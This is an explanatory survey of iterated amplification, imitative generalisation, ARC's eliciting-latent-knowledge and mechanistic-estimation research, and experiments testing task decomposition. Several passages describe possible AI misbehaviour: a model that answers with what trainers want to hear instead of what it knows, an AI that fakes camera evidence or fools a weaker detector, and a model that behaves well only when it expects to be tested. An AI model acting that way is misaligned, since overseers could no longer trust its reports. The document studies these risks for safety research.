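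Christiano described the disagreement as being about how far people can break down intellectual work, and he hoped to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks. He thought amplification could do things that seemed harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would find them harder. Neither had much evidence at the time. Yudkowsky's example is an effective objection if the workers are very weak, and Yudkowsky agreed that the difficulty would be smaller for a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But Christiano could not just choose long-lived workers, because nobody could collect enough month-long sessions to train on.

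### The price of imitating people

Yudkowsky's other main objection was to imitation itself. Amplification excited him because an exact copy of a trustworthy person's behaviour would be as trustworthy as the person, which is not true of an AI that has learned to win the person's approval. But copying someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. It is harder to build a program whose Go games scholars can't tell from those of the 19th-century master Shūsaku than to build one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

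An AI that can imitate people this well would therefore have to be very powerful already. Somebody could build a dangerous AI before anyone could build an imitator good enough to start amplification, which would put a careful developer behind. The developer would also need to trust the powerful imitator from the start, which is much of what amplification was supposed to make possible.

Less exact imitation would be easier to achieve, but Yudkowsky thought the safety guarantee might disappear very quickly. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano but is slightly less intelligent, it is probably still safe. But if the copy is only good enough that a human judge can't tell it from a person, it could be doing anything the judge can't detect.

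Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer, with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, to recognise harmful side effects, and he wanted other techniques to find situations in which the model would behave badly. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. With both, an imperfect copy would make many mistakes but wouldn't try to do harm. It might still not be competent enough for the work, which he listed as another problem amplification has to handle, so imperfect imitation may preserve safety and still fail on competitiveness.

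### Information that people can't get at

The objections about facts and skills share a cause, which Christiano called inaccessible information in a 2020 essay. For example, a developer can train a model to predict very well what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she then says. To make these predictions, the model probably represents what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts, and the model has no ready way to report them.

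Under Christiano's definition, information is accessible if people can check it directly, given other accessible information. It is also accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information would also provide it correctly. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next day may also predict the next month correctly. Information that people can't reach by repeatedly applying these two rules is inaccessible. A model's output that Neptune weighs 100 kg does not make the planet's weight accessible, because the output has to be real evidence about the planet.

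One commenter objected that accessibility through transfer might be of little use, because a developer who can't check the answers can't tell whether a model has transferred correctly.

Scientific theories can also rest on things that nobody observes, but Christiano worried less about these theories because they are usually simple. He worried more about judgments like an experienced programmer's sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. The programmer's best justification may be a long record of being right. A worker in the decomposition tree who can't see that record or find any argument for the conclusion has no reason to accept it.

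Christiano illustrated the competitive risk by imagining a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, trying two versions and keeping whichever scores better on something easy to measure. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, it would stop doing research and hiring well, and it would get into trouble with regulators. A competitor whose managers could judge these things intuitively would beat it. Christiano feared that people who rely on what is easy to measure would lose just as quickly to AI that takes everything into account.

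This only becomes dangerous if some AI can plan with inaccessible information for goals of its own. People need one particular quantity to be accessible, which is how well things are really going for them. An unaligned AI can pursue any long-term goal that benefits from more influence, so only one such goal needs to be accessible. Christiano gave Filan an extreme example, a model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. A developer can easily have it search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room. If the developer asks for the action that makes people happy, the model can predict what people would say about their happiness, which is not the same as how happy they are.

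Strategy-stealing could also break down here, since people can't adapt an unaligned AI's plan to their own ends unless they, or AI they trust, can recognise the version that would help them. Asked which knowledge amplification would never produce, Christiano said that what matters is whether an action leaves people in a good position. This depends on which technologies are valuable, the political situation and whether someone is manipulating them. A model may have learned to judge such things purely by trial and error, in which case no series of subquestions would lead to the same judgement.

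### Why training for plausible answers may backfire

A developer could try to bring out this knowledge by also training the model on questions people can't check, and rewarding answers that are at least plausible and consistent. The developer would be hoping that the easiest way to give such answers is to report what the model has worked out. Christiano's concern was that the model could also earn the reward by working out which answer the trainers will like best.

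Suppose training uses 1,000 questions about Alice. People can check 800 of the answers against what she says and does. The other 200 are about her thoughts, so people judge them by how believable they sound. An honest model gets all 1,000 right, but ten of its true answers about her thoughts sound wrong to the judges, so it scores 990. A model that gives correct answers where people can check and believable ones elsewhere scores 1,000, so training favours it over the honest model.

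If the judges make no mistakes, the two models score the same, but training may still produce the dishonest one. An honest model needs extra machinery to translate its picture of Alice's mind into words. The dishonest model already predicts how people react to things, so it only has to replace each question with one about what the trainers want to hear. A weak model would do this badly because it doesn't understand its trainers well enough, but Christiano thought that by the time models reached human level, this strategy would work at least as well as honesty.

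Checking answers for consistency is not enough to prevent this, since a capable model can also keep its answers consistent. In 2020 Christiano saw no obvious solution, but he found enough possible approaches to be excited about the problem. Using the model from one stage of training to help check the model at the next was one approach that gave him a little more hope.

This argument applies well beyond amplification, and it depends on how much important knowledge is inaccessible. A reviewer of the 2020 essay was more hopeful because human reasoning seems to hold up fairly well when people think for longer, and AI may inherit that property. Christiano told Filan that more optimistic researchers tend to expect AI to think quickly but in ways people can follow, and that he believed more than most people in what such thinking could achieve. Decomposition loses little if such thinking produces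 most of the value, but it could lose a great deal if a few decisive judgements in business or war depend on patterns that no one can explain.

### Verdicts on the method

In 2020, Christiano concluded that amplification, or the related method of having AI systems debate before a human judge, was unlikely to be a scalable solution on its own. He expected that amplification would eventually miss some knowledge, which the distilled models would then never have. He saw a significant chance that researchers would need totally different ideas.

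He also said he had not become more pessimistic. He was looking for the hard cases for amplification, which he expected to be hard for other methods too. He knew of no approach that made any progress on this one. Amplification dealt with more obvious gaps between people and AI, such as speed and experience, and he still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. The following year he told Filan there was about a 50-50 chance of finding some method that lets people do something like deep learning safely. That estimate covers any such method, so it doesn't conflict with his doubts about amplification alone.

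The commenter who had guessed at a 5% chance that doubling a project's time would be enough for an aligned version argued that safe distillation has limits, which would remain even if a tree could solve everything. The commenter still thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but expected it to need help from governance. Someone who agreed added that anyone who tries to get both efficiency and safety will probably get less efficiency than someone who tries only for efficiency.

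In May 2020, Hubinger assessed six forms of amplification separately. All but the first in the table use relaxed adversarial training, in which the developer also trains the model throughout to make catastrophe less likely, as judged by a person with the model's help.

| Form of amplification | Can a developer afford to train it? | Can the result do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with occasional inspections | Probably for intellectual work, but not for fine motor control; not if models rarely pass inspection | Only if HCH can |
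| Imitation, with adversarial training | Needs more oversight, but the model learns to pass it | Only if HCH can |
| Training for approval | Perhaps more easily, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one | Perhaps better than HCH, or worse if bad ideas sound convincing |
| Recursive reward modelling, which learns a reward from people's feedback | Needs feedback but no demonstrations, and can handle delayed results | Perhaps better than HCH, unless the models compete for control of the answer |
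| Imitation plus a reward for success at some task | Gets more feedback, but the developer has to run the task | Same as HCH if training finishes with imitation |
| Imitation alongside a separate trial-and-error learner | Puts few limits on the learner, but requires two models | Same as HCH if training finishes with imitation |

Hubinger left open whether HCH is capable enough. The forms of amplification that lead to HCH should be able to do the work if people can always split a task they can't do into easier ones, but not if the work needs flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. He added that only the people who supply the training data need to be good at splitting tasks, so a developer can choose and train them.

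Training for approval and recursive reward modelling could get around the limit because the models can suggest ideas that no person would have had, and people only have to recognise a good one. In Ramanujan's case, this would be enough to obtain the continued fraction. But using models this way also makes the system harder to trust. Every part of an HCH tree is a person whose methods the developer can influence, while the trees in the other two approaches also contain models that have learned to win approval or reward. Hubinger thought it would be difficult to guarantee what such a tree would do.

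## How proponents changed the method to pass the test

Christiano accepted much of this criticism and changed the method. He came to see decomposition mainly as a way to score a model during training, not as a source of answers for it to copy. He also proposed imitative generalisation, which is meant to give people knowledge that a network learns from data but no tree of workers could work out by reasoning.

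### Decomposition as a source of reward

People could ask a safe question-answering system what to do and then do it themselves, but they would be much slower than an unaligned AI that acts by itself. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that, to stay competitive, he would probably use such a system as a reward function instead. It would score the actions another model proposes, and the developer would train that model end to end on the scores.

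Suppose a team of people and models needs 500 model calls to score one delivery plan properly, so scoring 20,000 plans takes 10 million calls. The developer trains a reward model to predict these scores, uses it to train a planning model, and sells the planning model, which produces a plan in one call. If customers ask for a billion plans, oversight adds 1% to the total number of calls. The planning model can also use any method to produce its plans, so nobody has to split planning into steps small enough for a person to do.

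The overseers still have to understand what they are scoring. Christiano's example is an AI that writes emails. Its user can judge a draft before it goes out, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than the user which ones get a friendly reply. The user can wait for the reply before giving a score, or judge three years later whether the emails helped build a lasting friendship. Hindsight makes up for some of what the user doesn't know, but it also gives the AI more opportunities to manipulate the evidence the user will look at.

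Decomposition helps most when a model reaches its conclusions in steps. People can judge the tenth step much more easily if they have seen the facts that the model derived in the first nine. But the chain starts from facts and rules that the model absorbed from its training data, and people may be unable to check those. Imitative generalisation is an attempt to deal with these initial facts and rules.

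### Searching for notes

Christiano published the idea in 2020, a month after his essay on inaccessible information, and called it "learning the prior". It involves two sets of questions, the first of which, D, is large and pairs each question x with its right answer y. For example, D could contain forecasting questions from past years and their outcomes. The second set, D*, contains the questions the developer wants to answer, such as what will happen in the coming years.

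The usual approach is to train a network on D and then run it on D*. Many rules may fit D equally well, and which one the network learns depends on factors that have little to do with plausibility, such as how easily gradient descent can find the rule. This does little harm when the questions in D* resemble those in D, but when they differ, the network may follow a rule that no sensible person would have believed.

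If both sets were small, a person could study D and use what they learned to answer everything in D*. If only D* were large, people could answer a random sample of it, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest, because networks do well on more questions of the same kind. The problem is hard when D has billions of examples, more than anyone can study.

For this case, Christiano proposed searching for notes, Z, that contain what a person would have learned from D. In the simplest version they are a few pages of facts, rules of thumb and estimates. They can express uncertainty, for example by putting the number of people whom each patient infects somewhere between 2 and 3. People make two kinds of judgement about the notes. They judge how plausible the notes are in themselves, which gives Prior(Z). They also judge how likely an answer y is for an input x if everything in the notes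 is true. A model f learns to imitate this second kind of judgement, and f(y|x, Z) is the probability it gives to y. The developer then looks for the notes with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

where the sum runs over every example in D. Christiano calls the winning notes Z*. People use them to answer a random sample of D*, and a model that imitates these answers handles the rest.

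The formula is a version of Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent, the probability of the notes given the data is proportional to Prior(Z) multiplied by the probability of each answer in D given the notes. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum above. If f imitates people well, Z* is the set of notes that a person would find most probable after studying all of D, even though nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

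### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it with dog photos in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The people labelling the photos know what dogs are but can't identify all the breeds, and they have no guide. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, while some of those in D* are on grass. At least two rules fit the photos in D equally well. With invented scores, they might compare like this:

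| Notes | Log prior | Fit to the photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf | −20 | −50 | −70 |
| A photo shows a husky if the bottom half has many white pixels | −200 | −50 | −250 |

If D has 1,000 photos, a fit of −50 means that the notes typically give the correct label a probability of about 95%. Training an ordinary network doesn't favour the rule about the wolf-like dog, since both rules fit equally well, and white pixels may be easier to detect. In imitative generalisation, the human prior favours the wolf-like dog, because people find it very hard to believe that a breed of dog is defined by the ground it stands on. A labeller who gets a photo of a husky on grass, along with the winning notes, will call it a husky.

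The data can still outweigh the prior. If whoever labelled D had called every dog in a snowy photo a husky, the first rule might score only −400 for fit. Its total would then be −420, and the white-pixel rule would win with −250.

The search has to score far more notes than people could read, so the developer trains models to predict both kinds of judgement. People would struggle to give a page of notes a numerical score for plausibility, so they compare two pages and say which is more plausible. As the search moves on to new notes, the developer collects new judgements and retrains the models, so that the models are never used to score notes very different from those they were trained on.

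The method is for patterns too complicated for people to spot. Barnes pointed out that labellers wouldn't need it to identify dogs, because a developer could buy them a breed guide or let them look through D and make their own notes.

One reader asked whether the problem comes back in f, since f is also a network and might settle on strange rules too. The eventual answer was that strange rules matter when the questions change between training and use, and sampling from D* prevents this. Another reader saw a danger that sampling doesn't remove. Suppose f learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to any question. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only ensures good answers on average, and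 left rare failures to techniques such as adversarial training. He still considered the method progress, because without the notes nobody could tell which answers were good.

### Notes too long for anyone to read

A few pages of notes would not be enough to compete. Christiano recognised that forecasts made from them would be worse than those of a person who had practised on D for years, and he wanted forecasts at least as good as those of a network trained directly on D. That might take enough notes to fill a library.

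Amplification could let a person use such a library by asking helpers to find the relevant parts. Debate might work too. Two AI systems would argue about what to predict for x, assuming everything in the library is true, and the human judge would need to read only the short passages they cite. In a debate about a photo of a husky, for example, the judge might never need to read the entry on greyhounds.

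A model can represent the library implicitly by producing whatever part someone asks for, so nobody has to write it out in full. In the simplest design, the model receives a number i and returns the ith word. Christiano thought this would probably be too hard for the model, and he preferred a tree in which each complicated entry breaks down into slightly simpler ones, until they are simple enough for a person to read. If every entry breaks down into ten others, the twelfth level contains a trillion entries, but any of them can be reached in twelve steps, and the model only has to break down one entry at each step.

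The developer would represent each possible library as a compact numerical code, z, which the model can unpack into readable entries. The developer would then search for the code with the best score, rather than searching the libraries word by word. A person can't interpret the winning code and reads only the entries unpacked from it.

Judging whether a whole library is plausible is harder than using it to answer one question. Suppose it has 10,000 entries, and a person who reads any one of them considers it 99% likely to be true. If the entries are independent, the log prior of the library is about −100. If a single theory determines whether they are all true or all false, it is about −0.01. That difference could easily change which library is selected, and no one can read enough of the entries to see how they are related. Helpers might be able to work this out, but amplification would then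 have to reproduce a sensible person's background beliefs as well as give correct answers. Christiano described this as a slightly higher bar.

### Whether the search can keep up

For imitative generalisation to be competitive, finding Z* must be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D. Christiano thought it looked harder. Good notes may be harder to find than good weights. The model f has to learn how people would answer given any notes, which may be harder than learning to answer without notes. The developer also has to improve the notes and f together.

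Text is particularly awkward to search. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in a network would make the errors larger or smaller, then adjusts all the weights at once. A sentence can't be adjusted this way, because someone can change "fluffy" to "smooth" but can't make a hundredth of that change to see whether it helps.

Christiano suggested having people propose notes, or changes to the current notes, and training a model to imitate their proposals. The search could then move through the model's internal codes, which do change smoothly. This keeps up with ordinary training only if the imitation takes little compute compared with everything else and the codes are easier to search than a network's weights. Christiano found both quite plausible but had not tested either. He also noted that f has to be accurate only for notes close to the current ones, which might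 make it not much harder to learn than an ordinary model.

He was pleased to have replaced a philosophical difficulty with several technical ones. In 2020 he no longer knew of any potential fundamental obstacle to amplification or debate, although he accepted that one of the technical problems could still make the approach uncompetitive.

### What text can hold

By the following year Christiano was much less hopeful about text notes. He described Z to Filan as a reference manual that gradient descent produces for people to use. The developer gives people the manual, tells them to trust it, and has them do whatever the network would have been trained to do, such as predicting the next word of a web page. How well they do measures how good the manual is. A manual can easily hold plain facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, but Christiano thought developers were "completely screwed if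 that manual is in text" when it came to a network's knowledge more generally.

He gave the example of a network whose billion weights describe a simulation of atoms. At one word per weight, the manual would take more than seven years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Searching for the manual would be much harder than searching for the weights. Even someone who had absorbed it all would be able to locate only the atoms, not the people.

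Barnes had illustrated a similar difficulty with a blind person labelling dog photos. Written notes would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are from individual pixels, then build up to ears and tails. She suggested that Z could instead be a neural network with annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The labeller would run the network on a photo, see which annotated neurons respond, and decide on the breed. Nobody would have to explain the pixel calculations, and the developer could start from a network trained on D in the ordinary way, which would make the search much easier.

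However, the annotations might be wrong. If a search attached the label "husky detector" to the part of the network that responds to snow, the notes would fit D just as well. The human prior has to prevent this. A person who sees that the supposed husky detector responds only to snow, and not to the ears, tail or coat, should reject the annotation. People can do this for dogs because they already know which features make up a dog's appearance. They have much less knowledge to rely on when the network predicts how proteins fold.

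Barnes compared imitative generalisation to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, examine what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without using the network directly. Imitative generalisation skips the examination by searching from the start for something people can understand. Both require a form in which people can understand everything useful a network has learned, and Barnes considered it an open question whether one exists.

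### From notes to latent knowledge

About a year after proposing the method, Christiano conceded that competitive notes might have to look a lot like the weights of a network. A reader had described the method as compressing D into something a person can use. Christiano agreed, but pointed out that a trained network's weights are already a compressed version of D, and that the notes only have to compete with those weights. He therefore expected Z* to be about the same size as the weights. He had originally imagined a much larger Z that a model would represent implicitly, but had mostly moved away from that idea. He also suspected that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem.

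If Z is more or less a network, gradient descent should be able to find it about as easily as it finds a rival system's network. But people given a billion weights can't tell what they imply about anything they care about, so most of the difficulty moves from finding the knowledge to translating it.

This became the main subject of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021. That December, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* and, in *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

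The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and an added component, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developer wants the reporter to translate the predictor's information into answers. As with the questions about Alice's thoughts, training could instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer people would believe. Those answers are wrong only when a thief, or the AI itself, makes the camera show a false picture.

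Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. At one point the builder proposes using amplification or debate to speed up science, so that people learn whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker lets the builder assume that the AI assistants work as intended, but objects that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. For example, training a better version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, could cost far less than training a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

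This objection depends entirely on the competitiveness requirement, because a developer with an unlimited budget could keep paying for AI scientists until people understood enough. ARC wanted a method that takes only a little more computation than training the unaligned benchmark, and ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed to train the benchmark.

The builder next proposes imitative generalisation, which should share the efficiency of gradient descent because it searches directly for the picture of the world that best helps people predict. The breaker answers that the best picture may contain no diamonds or robbers. If it describes only atoms, people could forecast the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault. Someone could probably write a rule for finding a diamond among atoms, but Christiano and colleagues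 worried more about messy networks whose internal quantities don't correspond to any human concept.

Proponents did not think this settled the matter, because understanding an existing model may be much quicker than inventing it. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to everyday objects, even if discovering its rules ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. But proponents had no reliable way to turn this kind of understanding into a training method.

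The report also shows how Christiano's two changes would fit together. In a deliberately silly example, the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for delicious cakes. ARC would use imitative generalisation and amplification to find instructions that let people, with AI help, bake cakes that are just as good. A solution to the translation problem would connect any opaque parts of those instructions to things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive. People could then score predicted futures, and a reward model trained on their scores would train the final AI. ARC required the translating model to run about as fast as the benchmark and do about as well at the original task.

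In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the translation problem can be solved even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Researchers were still working on how to state the problem in 2026, when Friedl and colleagues formulated it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which represent how an AI's decisions and goals connect to the rest of its environment.

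### A looser standard at ARC

ARC's more recent work keeps a form of the competitiveness requirement but allows a much larger overhead. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train the model to lower that estimate. Testing on random inputs can't provide the estimate for very rare events, because an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ takes about 10¹⁸ tests to observe. But if the system's structure shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, one can estimate the three probabilities with about three million tests and multiply them.

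ARC wants an algorithm that does this in general. The algorithm receives a network M and an explanation of the network's structure, and produces an estimate G of the average output. Its simplest version has to satisfy

(G − 𝔼[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging 1/ε² random tests, so with ε = 0.1 the algorithm must be at least as accurate as 100 tests for about the same cost. ARC hopes that an algorithm that always matches random testing will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The full version also requires good estimates across many related questions, since otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

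ARC's algorithm must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible settings. If a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 settings tested, ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's algorithm would raise its estimate only for those 100 settings, giving an average of about 0.0001, unless the explanation supplied a reason for the pattern. This caution is useful against a model that behaves well whenever it is likely to be in a test.

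People don't need to understand the explanation, which can be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC has therefore dropped human-style decomposition from this part of its work, so the limits of text no longer matter there. Someone still has to build a detector that recognises catastrophes, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

ARC keeps the competitiveness requirement as a limit on the time spent finding explanations. In the version of the goal that matters most in practice, finding an explanation can take at most an amount of time proportional to the time needed to train the network. If the two times are equal, the alignment tax is 100%, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". By Christiano's earlier estimate of how fast AI costs fall, a 100% tax puts a developer about a year behind. That tax also fails his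 sublinear test, because half the computation goes to alignment however large the network becomes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal account, similarly describes the aim as a "manageable alignment tax" but gives no figure.

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC reported estimates significantly better than random sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the result doesn't show whether anyone can explain a trained network with an acceptable amount of resources. According to the ARC researcher's account, the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into a useful explanation.

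Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he described its work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gave a 20–30% chance of happening. If those methods did break down, developers might accept a larger tax than they would today, because no method with a smaller one would work.

He thought it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation. He was less confident in a second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and put the chance of that below 50%. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thought that if the second assumption was false, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

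## What experiments show about the cost of decomposition

Experiments can measure three parts of the competitiveness requirement: training cost, running cost and capability. Most studies of decomposed reasoning have measured only one of these, often against a weak baseline. The 2018 paper that proposed iterated amplification probably still contains the most direct test of training cost, because its experiments used the full loop of amplification and distillation and compared the result with direct training.

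### Five puzzles for a small model

Christiano and colleagues chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. In another, the model gets a map of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links and must find the shortest distance between two of them. The other three involve following a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, and finding the label of a group of connected points.

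A short program replaced the person who splits up questions. To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, the program queries the model for the item's position after six, then for where an item in that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. For comparison, the team also trained a model on correct answers with ordinary supervised learning.

Amplification learned all five puzzles and needed at worst modestly more training steps than ordinary training. Computation per question only doubled because the model trained on each target answer ten times, which took about as much computation as producing the answer. If the model had trained on each answer only once, amplification would have taken about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

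Amplification needed far fewer examples from outside, though. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. At one minute per example, a person would need 400 hours to supply 24,000 examples and more than 330,000 hours to supply 20 million.

The map puzzle illustrates what distillation can add. To find the first step on the way from x to y, the program asks the model this same question, gets another suggestion by asking again or picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever looks closer to y. A tree of workers following these instructions would never finish, because answering the question always requires asking it again. Training still succeeded because each round only had to improve slightly on the one before.

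The method trained efficiently on these puzzles, but a reliable way to split each one was already known. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

### People working in short turns

Ought studied whether people can split up problems. In one of the projects it lists under factored cognition, programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, using the notes and code left by earlier ones, then passed everything on to someone new. The organisers thought that one of these programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

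Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, working for 48 hours in total, or about 288 ten-minute turns. One chain of 41 players got most of the way to a solution but probably failed because of a single faulty line of code, which no player found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Turns went best when the previous player had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

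The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when they work in a relay. They declined to estimate how much slower the relay was than one person, and the results don't support a figure such as the 8 to 36 times obtained by dividing 48 hours by four. Fifteen of the puzzles got five turns or fewer, which is less than an hour of work, and the players had no practice in writing for a successor. Nobody solved the same puzzles alone under similar conditions. A relay is also a poor model of amplification, because the players added to one growing document instead of answering separate subquestions.

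Ought's later experiments used trees. In the experiment that Ought (2020) reported in January 2020, an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

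| What the judges' verdict was based on | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 65% |
| Subclaims as well, each with its own quotations | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The larger trees took 1,552 judgments and the smaller ones took 344, so Ought used four and a half times as much labour for a gain it did not consider established.

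Many of the errors came from evidence that was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The activists were called "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations, which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but no 200-character quotation could show this. The experiment tests capability, in the limited sense of judging arguments. It could not have shown decomposition doing better than reading the whole one-page review, because the correct answers came from an expert who had read all of it.

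One reader of this work didn't expect a small group of people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read, but thought amplification could still succeed because it relies on far larger trees and because software could automate or reuse parts of the decomposition. On this view, Ought picked tasks where success would have been strong evidence for factored cognition and failure would be weak evidence against it. That reading is fair, but it also means the experiments could do little to change a critic's mind. By 2022, Ought was publishing tools for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

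### Summarising a novel from its pieces

OpenAI tested decomposition on a realistic task with feedback from people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could read only 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People wrote or compared summaries of one passage or group at a time, so they did not have to read the book.

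Collecting the same kind of feedback on whole books would have taken more than 50 times as much labour per example as the method did, because someone would have had to read each book.

The summaries were much less impressive. Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 and paid two people to read each book, summarise it and rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, a score that human summaries sometimes got. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the individual steps that went into them, as one would expect if errors accumulate from step to step.

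Some of the errors came directly from the splitting. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up through details too small to include in any chapter's summary, and about mystery novels, where an early detail may turn out to matter only at the end.

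In this study, decomposition did very well on the labour part of training cost but fell short of people on capability. The study did not measure how much capability was lost by splitting the task, because no version of GPT-3 could read a whole novel, which left no end-to-end model for comparison. A better model might have avoided many of the errors with the same decomposition.

Wu and colleagues did not try distillation and expected it to save little computation when running the system. Most of the computation went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree, which a single model would still have to read. Distillation saves the most computation when the work is mainly reasoning about a short question, and much less when it is mainly reading.

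### Splitting up questions for a language model

EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. In one experiment, the model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either in one step or by simplifying one bracket at a time, following ten worked examples. In another, it had to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, using separate calls to split each question and combine the answers. Depth is the number of layers of brackets or functions.

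| Depth | Brackets, step by step | Brackets, direct | Functions, split up | Functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0% |

Writing out the steps lets a model do more computation, so EleutherAI also padded the direct questions with blank tokens to the same length. The padding made the direct answers slightly worse. The improvement therefore came from the steps, not from the extra length.

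On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored 21–22% with or without worked solutions, while random guessing would score 20%. The steps in these problems were harder and often only implied, such as knowing that distance is speed multiplied by time. These experiments compare capability against a model that must answer immediately, without writing out steps. That was a reasonable baseline for GPT-3 but is much too weak for today's models. Only the function experiment ran the steps in separate calls.

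In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared decomposition with a stronger baseline, a model that reasons in a chain of thought before answering. They put 1,200 questions to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In one condition, the model wrote and answered its own subquestions in a single text. In another, a fresh copy of the model answered each subquestion without seeing the original question.

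| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after mistakes were put into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Dividing the question barely reduced accuracy, but keeping the copies apart reduced it by nearly four points. Wrong answers rose from 14.0% to 18.2%, or by about a third. But the written reasoning became a better guide to how the model reached its answer. With separate copies, corrupting the reasoning left the answer unchanged much less often, so the model was probably relying on that reasoning more. Separate copies were also harder to bias, because a hint in the original question could not reach them.

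The accuracy gap probably understates how much decomposition hurts competitiveness, because it measures capability and leaves out the extra calls per question that the separate copies need. However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues only prompted the model with 14 worked examples and did not train it to split questions well. Amplification would train it to do so over many rounds, which might recover some of the lost accuracy.

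### Solutions that people can check

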